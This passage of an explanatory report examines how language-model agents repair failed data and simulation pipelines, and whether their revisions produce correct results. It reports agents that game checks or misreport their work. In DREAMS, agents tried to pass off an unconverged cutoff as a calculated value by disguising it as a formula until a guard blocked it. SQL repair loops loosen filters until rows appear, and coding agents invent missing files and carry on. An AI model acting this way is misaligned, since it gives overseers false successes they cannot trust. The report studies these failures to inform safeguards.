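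The correct repair is to read the file as Windows-1252 and make the number conversion strict, so that the next unreadable price stops the pipeline. The agent could have worked out most of this from the error message. Windows-1252 and Latin-1 differ only in the bytes from 0x80 to 0x9F, where Latin-1 has control characters that ordinary text almost never contains. A 0x80 just before a price is very likely a euro sign. The file could also be in Windows-1250, a Central European encoding that uses the same byte for the euro sign but different bytes for some letters. Either encoding would give the right total, but only the supplier can confirm which one is right for the names.

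### Memory repairs at Netflix and Pinterest

Large companies automated memory repairs without language models. In March 2024, Netflix published a post about extending the rule-based error classifier in its Pensive system. According to Parsers VC's *The Rise of Auto Remediation*, the company combined the classifier with a machine-learning service because memory errors had become especially troublesome. The podcast *Machine Learning Solution for Failed Job Auto Remediation* adds that the new system also handled errors the rules had left unclassified and substantially reduced costs.

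Pinterest's system is simpler because it needs no prediction. Loesing, a software engineer there, described it in a February post (Pinterest, 2026). The company runs more than 90,000 jobs a day on Apache Spark, an open-source system that splits a data job into tasks and spreads them over many machines. The tasks run inside executors, processes with a fixed amount of memory and number of processor cores. Tasks in the same executor share its memory.

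When an executor with 8 GB runs two tasks, each has an average share of 4 GB. If the executor runs out of memory, the scheduler can't easily tell which task was responsible. Uber, which built a similar system earlier, explains that a Java program's memory is very hard to divide among the threads that use it. Pinterest's scheduler therefore treats both tasks as failed. It first reserves two cores for each task instead of one, so each runs alone on an executor and can use the full 8 GB. This is quick because it uses existing executors. If a task fails again, the scheduler starts a larger executor with 12 GB, three times the original share, and can then go up to four times that share.

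Because most tasks never need this, engineers can set a job's memory for the 90th percentile of use rather than the maximum, and leave the few larger tasks to the retries. The company introduced the feature on one-off jobs and then on scheduled ones, starting with the least critical.

Out-of-memory failures fell by 96%. They had caused slightly more than 4.6% of job failures in late 2024, so at that share the change would remove about 4.4% of all failures. Loesing's measures of success are a lower rate of these failures, lower costs and less work for on-call engineers. These are reasonable for a memory change, because a job that finishes with more memory should produce the output its owner specified. They would be misleading for an encoding change, since the Latin-1 repair also removes a failure, saves an engineer's time and costs almost nothing to run.

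The repair had a side effect on another safeguard, which stops Pinterest's clusters from sending tasks to machines with too many failures. This safeguard was excluding many machines because of out-of-memory errors, so Pinterest stopped counting those errors when the new feature was on.

An upper limit on memory protects other jobs on the cluster and also controls the cost of a repair. The 2024 Airflow Summit talk *Adaptive Memory Scaling for Robust Airflow Pipelines* shows code that doubles a task's memory on every retry. A task that starts with 8 GB and has three retries would request 64 GB on its last attempt. If a bug makes the task use up any amount of memory, the larger requests add cost without fixing the failure. A model is better suited to diagnosing such a bug, and Pinterest has a separate agent for this called Medic. Profirovic, a Pinterest engineer, presents it as a tool for troubleshooting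 failed Spark jobs.

### Agents that change solver settings

In simulations of materials, researchers have gone further and let agents adjust both kinds of parameter. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates a material's properties, such as its energy or magnetism, from an approximate quantum-mechanical description of its electrons. The program starts with a guess about where the electrons are and refines it repeatedly until successive rounds agree, or until it reaches a limit and stops.

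Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMS*, describe a group of agents that plan such calculations, run them on a computing cluster and repair those that fail. When a job fails, a convergence agent reads its input, output and error files and recommends new settings with a reason for each. The main agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. The paper lists five typical recommendations:

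| Setting | Recommendation | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cutoff | Raise to 80 rydbergs | How finely the program describes the electrons |
| Smearing width | Raise to 0.03 | How sharply it separates filled from empty electron states |
| Mixing factor | Lower from 0.7 to 0.3 | How much of each new result enters the next guess |
| Mixing method | Change to "local-TF" | How the program combines old and new guesses |
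| Maximum rounds | Raise from 200 to 300 | How long the program keeps trying |

The first two are analysis parameters, because they change the energy the program calculates. The last three mainly affect whether it reaches a result at all. An agent whose only goal is to finish the job could choose any of them.

The distinction matters in DREAMS's main test, which is to find the most stable site for a carbon monoxide molecule on a platinum surface. The answer depends on a small difference between energies from separate calculations. If the agent changes the cutoff in only one of them, part of the energy difference comes from the cutoff. DREAMS's instructions therefore require all the calculations in a comparison to use the same cutoff, smearing and other settings that affect the energy. When some calculations failed, the agents changed only the mixing and other solver controls, because these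 "only affect the path to convergence". They rejected a change to the smearing width.

Smearing may have affected the results in a different comparison in the paper. Using another version of the theory to calculate the energy difference, DREAMS got an average of −0.12 electronvolts and a human expert got −0.13. Wang and colleagues suggest that DREAMS's larger smearing width and looser convergence tolerance may explain the gap.

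The agents' rule that solver controls don't affect the energy holds when a calculation has only one stable solution. Some magnetic materials have several, and the path the solver takes can determine which one it finds. A setting that is safe to adjust for one material may therefore change the result for another.

DREAMS also has a safety guard that checks where values come from. Each time an agent uses an earlier result, ordinary code checks that the result exists in a permanent record and that the number matches. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges whether each setting makes sense and whether the settings are consistent with each other.

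In one run the agents tested cutoffs from 40 to 80 rydbergs, but the energy was still changing too much at the top of the range, so the selection tool did not recommend a value. The agents tried to record 80 as a calculated result anyway, first by submitting the formula $x_0$ with $x_0 = 80$, and then $x_0 \times 1.0$, but the judge rejected both. They continued with 80 as a provisional value, but the guard blocked its use as support for a final result. They eventually ran a wider test, which gave 95.

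Wang and colleagues ran the platinum task at least three times with the guard and three times without it. Without the guard, the agents attempted all 26 essential steps but carried out only 81% of them correctly. In tests of the slab's thickness and the empty space above it, the calculations hadn't converged, so the agents chose settings that seemed reasonable and carried on. The final answer was still within 0.2% of the human expert's, partly because errors in the separate energies cancelled out. With the guard, all 26 steps succeeded and the error was 0.1%, but the agents used about 13 times as many input tokens.

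The guard's code can guarantee that a number matches the record, but a model decides whether a setting is suitable, and that judgment can be wrong. In a test of 145 realistic cases, Opus 4.8 missed five defects and raised two false alarms. The planning agent can also overrule warnings. It did so when the calculations for the bare surface and for the surface with carbon monoxide used different solver controls, because it judged that those controls don't change the final energy.

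### How much log-based repair adds

*AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the second system, provides the comparison with fixed rules. It uses agents to plan each calculation, monitor it, repair failures and review the results. Code checks the program's log every ten minutes for known error messages and signs of trouble, such as an energy that keeps oscillating. A language model occasionally reads the log too. If the calculation is going wrong, a recovery agent receives the current settings, the last 30 lines of the convergence log and an extract from the main output file. It then proposes new settings, and can try up to three times per step.

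The test had 34 tasks from the documentation of VASP, a widely used DFT program. A task counted as a success if its calculations converged and the output passed the benchmark's checks. The rule-based baseline, which selects a prewritten workflow and uses no language model, solved 23. The "open-loop" baseline uses a model to plan the workflow at the start, then follows fixed rules.

| Model | Open-loop | Full AutoDFT |
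|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 31 |

The full system did better with all four models, although these results come from single runs and the documentation may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

Error repair accounts for only some of the improvement. Yang and colleagues ran several versions of their system three times each with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed plan with model-chosen settings solved 76.5% of tasks on average. Letting the model repair errors raised this to 81.4%, but the ranges overlapped, with 25 to 27 tasks solved per run without repair and 26 to 29 with it. The full system also chooses each step's settings based on earlier results and reviews steps that finished without an error. It solved 31 tasks (91.2%) in every run. Without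 the review, it solved 28.

A calculation of nickel oxide's band gap shows why the review matters. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. Nickel oxide is an insulator with a measured gap of 4.0 electronvolts, but the first calculation converged without an error and gave a gap of zero, as in a metal. An agent that acts only on error logs would have found nothing to repair. The reviewing model ordered another attempt because the result was wrong for an insulator.

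The repair took many attempts. The agents changed the mixing settings to stabilise a different magnetic solution, so in this material a setting for the path to a solution also affected the result. They also changed the Hubbard $U$, a correction for electrons that stay close to their atoms, and eventually obtained a non-zero gap in line with a reference calculation. A larger $U$ tends to widen the gap in materials of this type, so adjusting it until a gap appears provides little independent evidence that the gap is right. The experimental value is known for nickel oxide, but for a new material the agent's expectation could be wrong, and the same process would move the result towards that wrong value.

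AutoDFT's success rate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its results. AutoDFT calculated the properties of 20 materials for comparison with a public database. On the 16 materials for which all three models produced every property, the average band-gap error was 0.80 electronvolts with GPT-5.2, 0.46 with Gemini and 0.30 with Claude, even though GPT-5.2 had solved the most benchmark tasks. The database values are calculated rather than measured, so some of the differences may reflect a choice of method rather than a mistake.

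Some failures do require changing an analysis parameter. AutoDFT's instructions to the recovery agent give the example of a calculation with a positive total energy. One possible cause is a smearing method designed for metals, which can produce meaningless results for an insulator. In that case the correct repair is to change the smearing, since more rounds or gentler mixing would not help.

### Settings that can move only one way

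*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Sharma, 2026) gives the model much less freedom. The system audits published studies of a family of two-dimensional materials by extracting each study's settings from the text, rerunning some of the calculations, and comparing the results. The model, Qwen3 4B, is small enough to run on a laptop, and newer Qwen models have since surpassed it.

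After each calculation, the model may choose one of four actions: use a finer spatial grid (a higher "mesh cutoff"), use a larger set of functions to describe the electrons, sample the crystal more densely, or stop. Each setting moves up a fixed list of values, and code rejects any proposal that would reduce the computation required. Only code can declare that a calculation has converged, which it does when two successive calculations differ by at most 5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom in energy and 0.5% in lattice constant, the distance over which the crystal's pattern repeats. The process ends after at most six rounds or four hours.

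These rules guarantee that the agent can't make a calculation converge by lowering the precision or loosening the tolerance. If the agent stops too early, the calculation remains unconverged. In the earlier example, the same kind of rule would have prevented the agent from loosening the tolerance to stop at 91.1.

However, the rules don't guarantee that the result is right. In the main set of runs, the model chose the finer grid all 24 times. Comparing two successive calculations could therefore show only that the grid was fine enough. The functions that describe the electrons stayed the same, so the test couldn't reveal any error they caused. The recalculated lattice constants were on average larger than the published ones, which Sharma attributes to the difference in those functions.

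Across eight comparisons, the average deviation was 2.3%. Six were within 2%, and one material was off by about 6.9%. These figures exclude materials whose structure changed to a different type during the calculation. They provide little evidence about repair, because no calculation failed and the agent meant to diagnose errors from logs never ran. The model made the same choice every time, so a single line of code could have replaced it in these runs.

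A rule that lets an agent change a parameter in only one direction works only if that direction is known to be safer. A pipeline owner could let an agent tighten a tolerance but not loosen it, or reduce the number of skipped rows but not increase it. Text encodings and join keys have no safer direction, and neither do some numerical settings. For example, a large smearing width can distort the energy, while a very small one can prevent the calculation from converging.

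### What a restricted schema prevents

AutoDFT and Sharma's system also restrict the model's answer to a schema, which is a list of fields the model may fill in and the type of value each accepts. The fields for AutoDFT's recovery agent include new calculation settings, a new sampling grid, the version of VASP to run, a confidence score and a short explanation. Code rejects incomplete or invalid answers. Sharma's system applies the schema while the model is writing, so the model can produce only text that fits.

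A schema lists the changes a model may make, so how well it protects the output depends on which parameters it includes. If it includes only resource parameters with upper limits, the model can't alter the result, even if it misdiagnoses the fault. AutoDFT's schema lets the model replace the whole set of calculation settings, including ones that change the energy. The schema therefore keeps repairs orderly and easy to audit but leaves most of the scientific risk.

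A schema may lead a model to invent values. Sharma's system used a model to extract settings from papers, and when a paper didn't give a value, the model sometimes filled the field with a placeholder such as 0.0 or 1.0. It also inserted numbers it had apparently memorised, such as the lattice constant of a well-known material in the record of an unrelated one. All of these answers fitted the schema. A separate check that looked for each number in the paper removed 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test.

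That check can also miss errors. In one case the model assigned pure silicon a lattice constant that a paper had reported for a compound of silicon and sulphur. The record passed because the number was in the paper and the quotation was genuine. Sharma found the mistake by hand.

Code that corrects a model's answer can also change a result. If the model proposes a mesh cutoff below 50 or above 2,000 rydbergs, Sharma's system replaces it with 350. The new value is plausible, but it isn't necessarily the one the original study used. The system logs each replacement so that a reader can see the number came from the code rather than the study.

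For the price file, an owner might write a schema with one field, the encoding, that permits UTF-8, Latin-1 and Windows-1252. An agent that chose Latin-1 would satisfy the schema and still lose €5,000. The owner could remove Latin-1 from the list, but would first have to realise that Latin-1 accepts every byte, so decoding with it never fails, even when it is the wrong encoding.

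## Does repeated revision reach the right answer?

An agent that read the price file as Latin-1 might choose Windows-1252 if it reviewed its repair. Repair loops rely on such reviews improving the result, which depends largely on what the agent learns between attempts. It may receive outside feedback, such as an error message, a test result or a list of broken rules. If the model only rereads its own work, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction.

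### A model with two rates

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. In each round of revision, the agent fixes a wrong answer with probability $a$ and breaks a right one with probability $b$. If a share $c$ of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

$$c' = c(1-b) + (1-c)a$$

The first term is the share of answers that stay right, and the second is the share that the agent corrects. The total share of right answers stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens at $a/(a+b)$. Each round multiplies the distance from that limit by $1-a-b$.

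If each round fixes a wrong answer with probability $a = 0.2$ and breaks a right one with probability $b = 0.05$, accuracy approaches 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. An agent that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% after one round and 77% after eight. An agent that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and 81% after eight. The second agent gets worse even though it is four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

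The limit applies to accuracy across all answers, and individual answers don't settle. Once accuracy reaches 80%, each round still makes 4% of all answers wrong and corrects another 4%. The result of a single pipeline would therefore have an 80% chance of being right whenever the loop stops after that.

A round of revision helps only if $a/b$ is greater than $c/(1-c)$. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that this threshold rises steeply with accuracy, from 3 when 75% of answers are right to 19 when 95% are. At 95%, an agent that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

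*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined the two rates. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues estimated both rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Stronger models have since replaced all eight.

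If $b = 0$, the share of right answers approaches 100% for any $a$ above zero. A perfect outside check makes $b = 0$ by ending the loop as soon as the answer is right. When Yang and colleagues gave models such a check, accuracy approached 100%. This result is not guaranteed if the check sometimes accepts wrong answers.

A real repair loop may not meet the model's assumptions. The rates have to stay the same from round to round, but they can change if some faults are harder to fix than others. Suppose half of the wrong answers are fixable, and the agent has a 40% chance of fixing each of those in any round. It fixes 20% of all the wrong answers in the first round but only 15% of the remainder in the second, because a smaller share of them is fixable. Each answer must also depend only on the one before it. Yang and colleagues showed the language model only its latest answer, whereas a repair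 agent usually sees its earlier attempts too.

The rates also depend on the task and on what the model receives, so an owner can't look them up for a given model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise its answers to 500 arithmetic problems after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones. When Mistral revised its answers using Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke only 10 of its 173 right ones. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of 357 working programs, and 100 when the model also received material from a second model. These were older open models, but the results suggest that more information doesn't always help a repair agent.

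### Revision without outside feedback

In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. In one test, GPT-4, now several generations old, answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly at first, but only 183 after revision. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, Reitich points out, revision must have made between eight and 17 right answers wrong. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers, its score rose to 195. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback is available.

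More recent work shows that the outcome varies widely. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the combinations show why the starting point matters:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---:|---:|
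| Right before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 122 of 349 (35%) |
| Right answers broken | 44 of 230 (19%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) |
| Right after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Limit implied by these rates | 65% | 87% |

The two models corrected wrong answers at the same rate. The larger one changed right answers to wrong ones far less often, but it still lost accuracy because it started above the accuracy that repeated revision approaches. Stronger open models have since replaced both.

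The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising their answers to the reading task. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral instruction. Compared with that instruction, the more forceful requests to change answers added more errors than corrections.

Revision helps most when the model can check its answer against rules it already has. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. After one revision, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed right answers to wrong ones in more than 2.1% of all cases.

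On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, revision changed Haiku's accuracy from 35.0% to 34.5%. That small change hides how many answers switched between right and wrong. Revision corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong, about a quarter in total. Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since this test.

Some pipeline repairs resemble the logic puzzle. For example, an agent can add up the district totals again to check that they match the city total. But rechecking its work won't help it determine whether the supplier meant trips to match zones by pick-up or drop-off point, because it has no information that settles the question.

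Newer models tend to gain more from reviewing their answers. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 GPT, Grok and Gemini models to choose the best of four computer system designs, using a simulator with a planted error. In half the problems, the error made the simulator recommend the wrong design. In the other half, it changed the predictions, but the recommended design was still the best. Each model made 174 choices, then had to review each one and name any flaw in the simulator that mattered.

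| Model | Right before | Fixed | Broken | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

Twelve of the 13 models ended with more right choices than they started with. GPT-6 Astra got 88% of its first choices right and still improved, which was possible only because it changed so few right choices to wrong ones. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

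The models received no new evidence before the review, but they could open files they had skipped earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered part of the simulator in 4% of its first turns, but had read it by the end of the review in 80% of conversations. Some of its gain therefore probably came from reading more rather than from thinking again. The request to look for a flaw may also have made models too suspicious. All 15 times GPT-5.6 Terra changed a correct choice to a wrong one, it did so by abandoning a sound recommendation.

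Rounds of revision after the first seem to add little. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), two small Qwen3 models had up to three rounds of correction, and the first produced most of the improvement. Even when the system accepted a new answer only if it raised the system's own score, later rounds brought no further gain and sometimes a slight loss. A model can also reach a right answer and then lose it within a single stretch of reasoning. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, made this error at rates from 3% to 19%, depending on the benchmark.

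Models are more likely to point out an error when it doesn't appear to be their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some trials, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of trials when a memory entry repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53% to 93% when a user message repeated the claim. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 trials for each condition. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

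The change mainly made errors visible and didn't necessarily make more of the final answers right, because the models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That could still be useful in a pipeline, where a person may read the agent's diagnosis. A harness could repeat the diagnosis to the agent as a tool message and ask for an audit. However, the claim in these trials was always wrong, so the results are evidence about how often models catch errors but not about how often they would reject a correct diagnosis.

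Another way to distance a model from its work is to have it review the finished product in a new conversation that contains nothing else. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews using F1, which combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its findings that were real.

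A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The difference between the fresh review and the single review was not significant. The first version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but it was no longer significant after Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. The fresh session found only 27% of the errors, so it is a weak safeguard by itself. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

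### Revision with perfect feedback

Revision can fail because the feedback is poor or because the model responds poorly to it. Jiang and colleagues separated these causes in the writing tasks described earlier, where code reported every broken rule. The loop ended as soon as a draft met every rule, so revision could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

With $b = 0$ and a constant $a$ above zero, the two-rate model predicts that every system will approach 100%. On the tasks with an exact word count, some of the 19 models were heading there and others were not:

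| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Qwen3 14B fixed 3 to 4% of its remaining failures in each of the first three rounds and none in the eighth, so a forecast from the early rounds would have been too optimistic. The share of remaining failures that GPT-5.6 Sol fixed rose from 29% in the first round to about 75% in the fourth.

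Neither the quality of the first draft nor model size explains these differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts, Llama finished 42 to 77 percentage points ahead. Llama also did much better than Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large.

Across the three task families, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained a draft that was byte-for-byte identical to an earlier one, and many ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among runs on the word-count tasks that were still failing after four revisions, those with more repetition had much lower odds of later success.

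When the researchers let 144 selected failed runs continue to round 32, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of room for more text. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation got more runs out of their loops but had much less effect on success. On selected word-count tasks, it made Llama 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step but only 11 points more likely to succeed in the end.

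A harness can compare each proposed repair with the earlier ones and escalate when the agent repeats itself, instead of using up the remaining attempts. Neither step needs a model's judgment. A repeating run can still recover, but this is unlikely.

With repeated revision, the best models in the study nearly always succeeded. Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0% across the three families and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.8%, although both rarely met an exact word count on the first draft. Their makers have since released stronger models. Someone who uses such a model for similar tasks, with an equally complete checker, can reasonably expect the loop to succeed.

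Perfect feedback doesn't make models converge in general. Qwen3 1.7B averaged only 17.4% with the same kind of feedback, and even the high rates are not guarantees.

### When the feedback is a database error

Databases give less complete feedback. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, April 2026) describes a system that turns questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language. If a query fails, the model receives the database's error code, message and any hint, such as the name of a similar column, and writes a new query, with up to five repairs allowed. The system accepts the first query that runs without an error and returns at least one row, regardless of how the model rates it.

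Ijaz tested five models on 75 questions about artificial databases and on 437 questions from BIRD, a benchmark built on large real-world databases. Newer models have replaced all five. A broken query here means a question the model got right without the loop and wrong with it.

| Model | Artificial data, accuracy (%) | Broken | BIRD, accuracy (%) | Broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3 → 53.3 | 0 | 43.5 → 43.2 | 24 |
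| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 → 54.7 | 2 | 43.7 → 46.5 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 → 48.0 | 4 | 44.4 → 49.0 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.0 → 57.3 | 0 | 37.1 → 40.5 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.0 → 46.7 | 6 | 40.7 → 39.4 | 17 |

The loop raised accuracy in six of the ten cases and lowered it in four. On BIRD, it made at least 17 correct answers wrong for every model. GPT-OSS-120B gained the most there because it fixed about 39 queries and broke 19. Qwen3-32B broke slightly fewer but fixed only about 11.

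Ijaz traces the broken queries to the rule about empty results. The loop immediately accepted correct queries that returned rows, but it treated correct queries with no rows to return as failures. The model then had to "repair" them, usually by loosening a filter until they returned rows. Some of the losses may also reflect random variation, since the models ran at a setting that allows slightly different outputs each time.

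The rule also fails in the opposite case, when a wrong query returns rows. This fault is silent, so the loop accepts the query. Even with the loop, every model answered fewer than half of the BIRD questions correctly.

A single repair was sometimes worse than none. On BIRD, Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.7% with no repairs, 38.0% with one, and 46.5% with up to five. Someone who tested only one repair limit could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether repair helps.

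### What control theory would require

Engineers have long had mathematical proofs that some feedback loops settle on their target, and it is tempting to apply these proofs to language models. A thermostat, for example, measures the gap between the room's temperature and the setting, then heats the room to reduce it. In the simplest case, each correction removes a fixed proportion $k$ of the error $e$:

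$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t$$

The error shrinks to zero if $k$ is between 0 and 2. Suppose a text is 100 words too long. With $k = 0.5$, the excess falls to 50 words, then 25, then 12.5. With $k = 2.5$, the text becomes 150 words too short, then 225 too long, and the error keeps growing. With $k = 0$, nothing changes. The proof therefore requires knowing how the system responds to a correction. For a heater, an engineer can measure this or calculate it from physics.

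Jiang and colleagues measured how ten open models responded to requests for different changes in length to the same draft. Each model had a recognisable pattern, which largely reappeared on new texts. Qwen3 32B cut too much when asked to shorten a text and added too little when asked to lengthen it. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for any request between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

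A good response to one request didn't ensure success over several rounds. Gemma 2 9B's median edit came fairly close to the requested length, but the model completed only 29.6% of the word-count tasks within eight revisions. A proof that repeated revision succeeds would need a limit on the error after every edit, which a median doesn't provide. The tasks also required certain phrases, which an edit to the length could remove.

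*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) applies the terms of control theory directly. The language model takes the place of the heater, and an error detector takes the place of the thermometer. The detector compares five separately generated solutions, prompts the model to rate its confidence, and has it check whether each step follows from the last. It combines the results into an error score between 0 and 1. The system then requests a targeted correction and returns to the previous version if the score rises by more than 0.1.

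On 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4 answered 79.8% correctly with this method, compared with 58.4% without correction and 73.6% with the best alternative. The gains are useful, but GPT-4 is an old model, and it also generated the test tasks, which human annotators then checked.

The control theory doesn't guarantee that revision reduces the true error, because its equations include the model's response as an unspecified function. Wu and colleagues define convergence as a change of less than 0.05 in the error score between rounds, and that score comes from the model's own outputs. If the model gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence twice, the score stays the same and the loop counts as converged. A limit of three rounds ensures that the loop ends, and it would work equally well without the theory.

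Some pipeline repairs are predictable enough for such a proof. Doubling a step's memory on each retry, as in the earlier example, eventually meets any fixed requirement if the cluster has enough memory. No comparable rule determines which encoding a language model will try after an error message about the byte 0x80.

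## A run that finishes and a result that is right

Doubling a step's memory until it finishes is a sound repair because memory was the only thing missing. When an agent changes an encoding or a filter and the step then finishes, trusting the output takes a longer argument:

1. The step failed for the cause the log names.
2. The agent's change removes that cause.
3. The change alters nothing else that matters to the output.
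4. The step now finishes and passes its checks.

Therefore, the output is right.

The conclusion can be false even when all four premises are true. Suppose the taxi pipeline's joining step runs out of memory, the agent raises the limit, and the new table passes a check on its columns. If the trips table arrived with half its rows missing, the output is still wrong. The argument needs a further premise, either that the step would have produced the right output if it hadn't failed or that its checks reject every wrong output, and an error log doesn't provide evidence for either one.

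A false success is a step or run that is reported as successful but has the wrong output. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured how often repair ends in a false success. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each of 30 questions about European statistics three times by writing programs that fetched data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. An answer counted as right only if the program ran and its dataset, filters, values, unit and format were all correct. When a program failed, the harness returned the error and allowed up to two repairs.

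Twenty of the 90 runs needed repair. All 20 then finished, but only 14 gave the right answer. Of the 70 runs that finished without repair, 55 were right. Repaired runs were therefore right slightly less often (70% against 79%), though with so few runs the difference may be due to chance. In total, 21 of the 90 runs ended without an error but gave a wrong answer.

In another condition, the harness responded to a failure by resending the original request without mentioning the error. The model again got 69 of 90 answers right. The error messages helped a few more programs run (90 instead of 87) but had no measurable effect on accuracy. Blind retries can work when a model writes a new program each time. A nightly pipeline runs the same program on the same file, so a blind retry would fail on the same bad byte.

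### The step failed for the cause the log names

In the personal assistant that Wu studied, an evening digest failed two days in a row because daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply gave the reason, but three layers of software each dropped part of it before passing the error on. The error in the log was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which usually points to trouble between two servers. An agent reading that log might reasonably have checked the network, although it was working.

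Even an accurate error message may describe only where a fault surfaced. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) planted single faults, such as a renamed column or a wrong join key, in working data pipelines and asked agents to find the object responsible. Seven models attempted each of the 64 tasks twice and found the right object 48% of the time on average, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy fell as the fault moved further upstream from the symptom, although few tasks tested the longest distances. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

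The team also recorded which tables, logs and definitions each agent opened. They called a correct diagnosis unsupported if the agent had inspected fewer than half of the objects that linked the fault to the symptom. Of 326 correct diagnoses in tasks with an explicit error, 75 were unsupported, compared with none of the 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults. An error message can evidently let an agent name the right cause without tracing it, for instance by naming the missing column. Such guesses are often right, but the agent has little evidence for telling when they are wrong.

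Many logs do show the cause of a failure, which supports the case for automation. "Command not found" means that a program is missing or that the system is looking in the wrong place. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* reports that root causes at SAP typically appear in the log of the most downstream failed job. This is because, in a software build, one job starts others and fails when they fail, so the last failed job in the chain is usually where the trouble began. In a data pipeline, however, the most downstream step is the one furthest from the source data. It may crash because of a problem that earlier steps didn't catch, like the revenue report that divided by zero after half the trips went missing.

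### The change removes that cause

An agent can remove an error and leave its cause in place, so a rerun without the error does not show that the cause is gone. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that when researchers withheld files that coding agents needed, some agents wrote the missing file themselves, invented its contents and carried on.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Opus model reported the gap in all eight trials, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. Anthropic has since released stronger models. If an agent in a pipeline invented a zone table, the "file not found" error would go away, but the real zones would still be missing.

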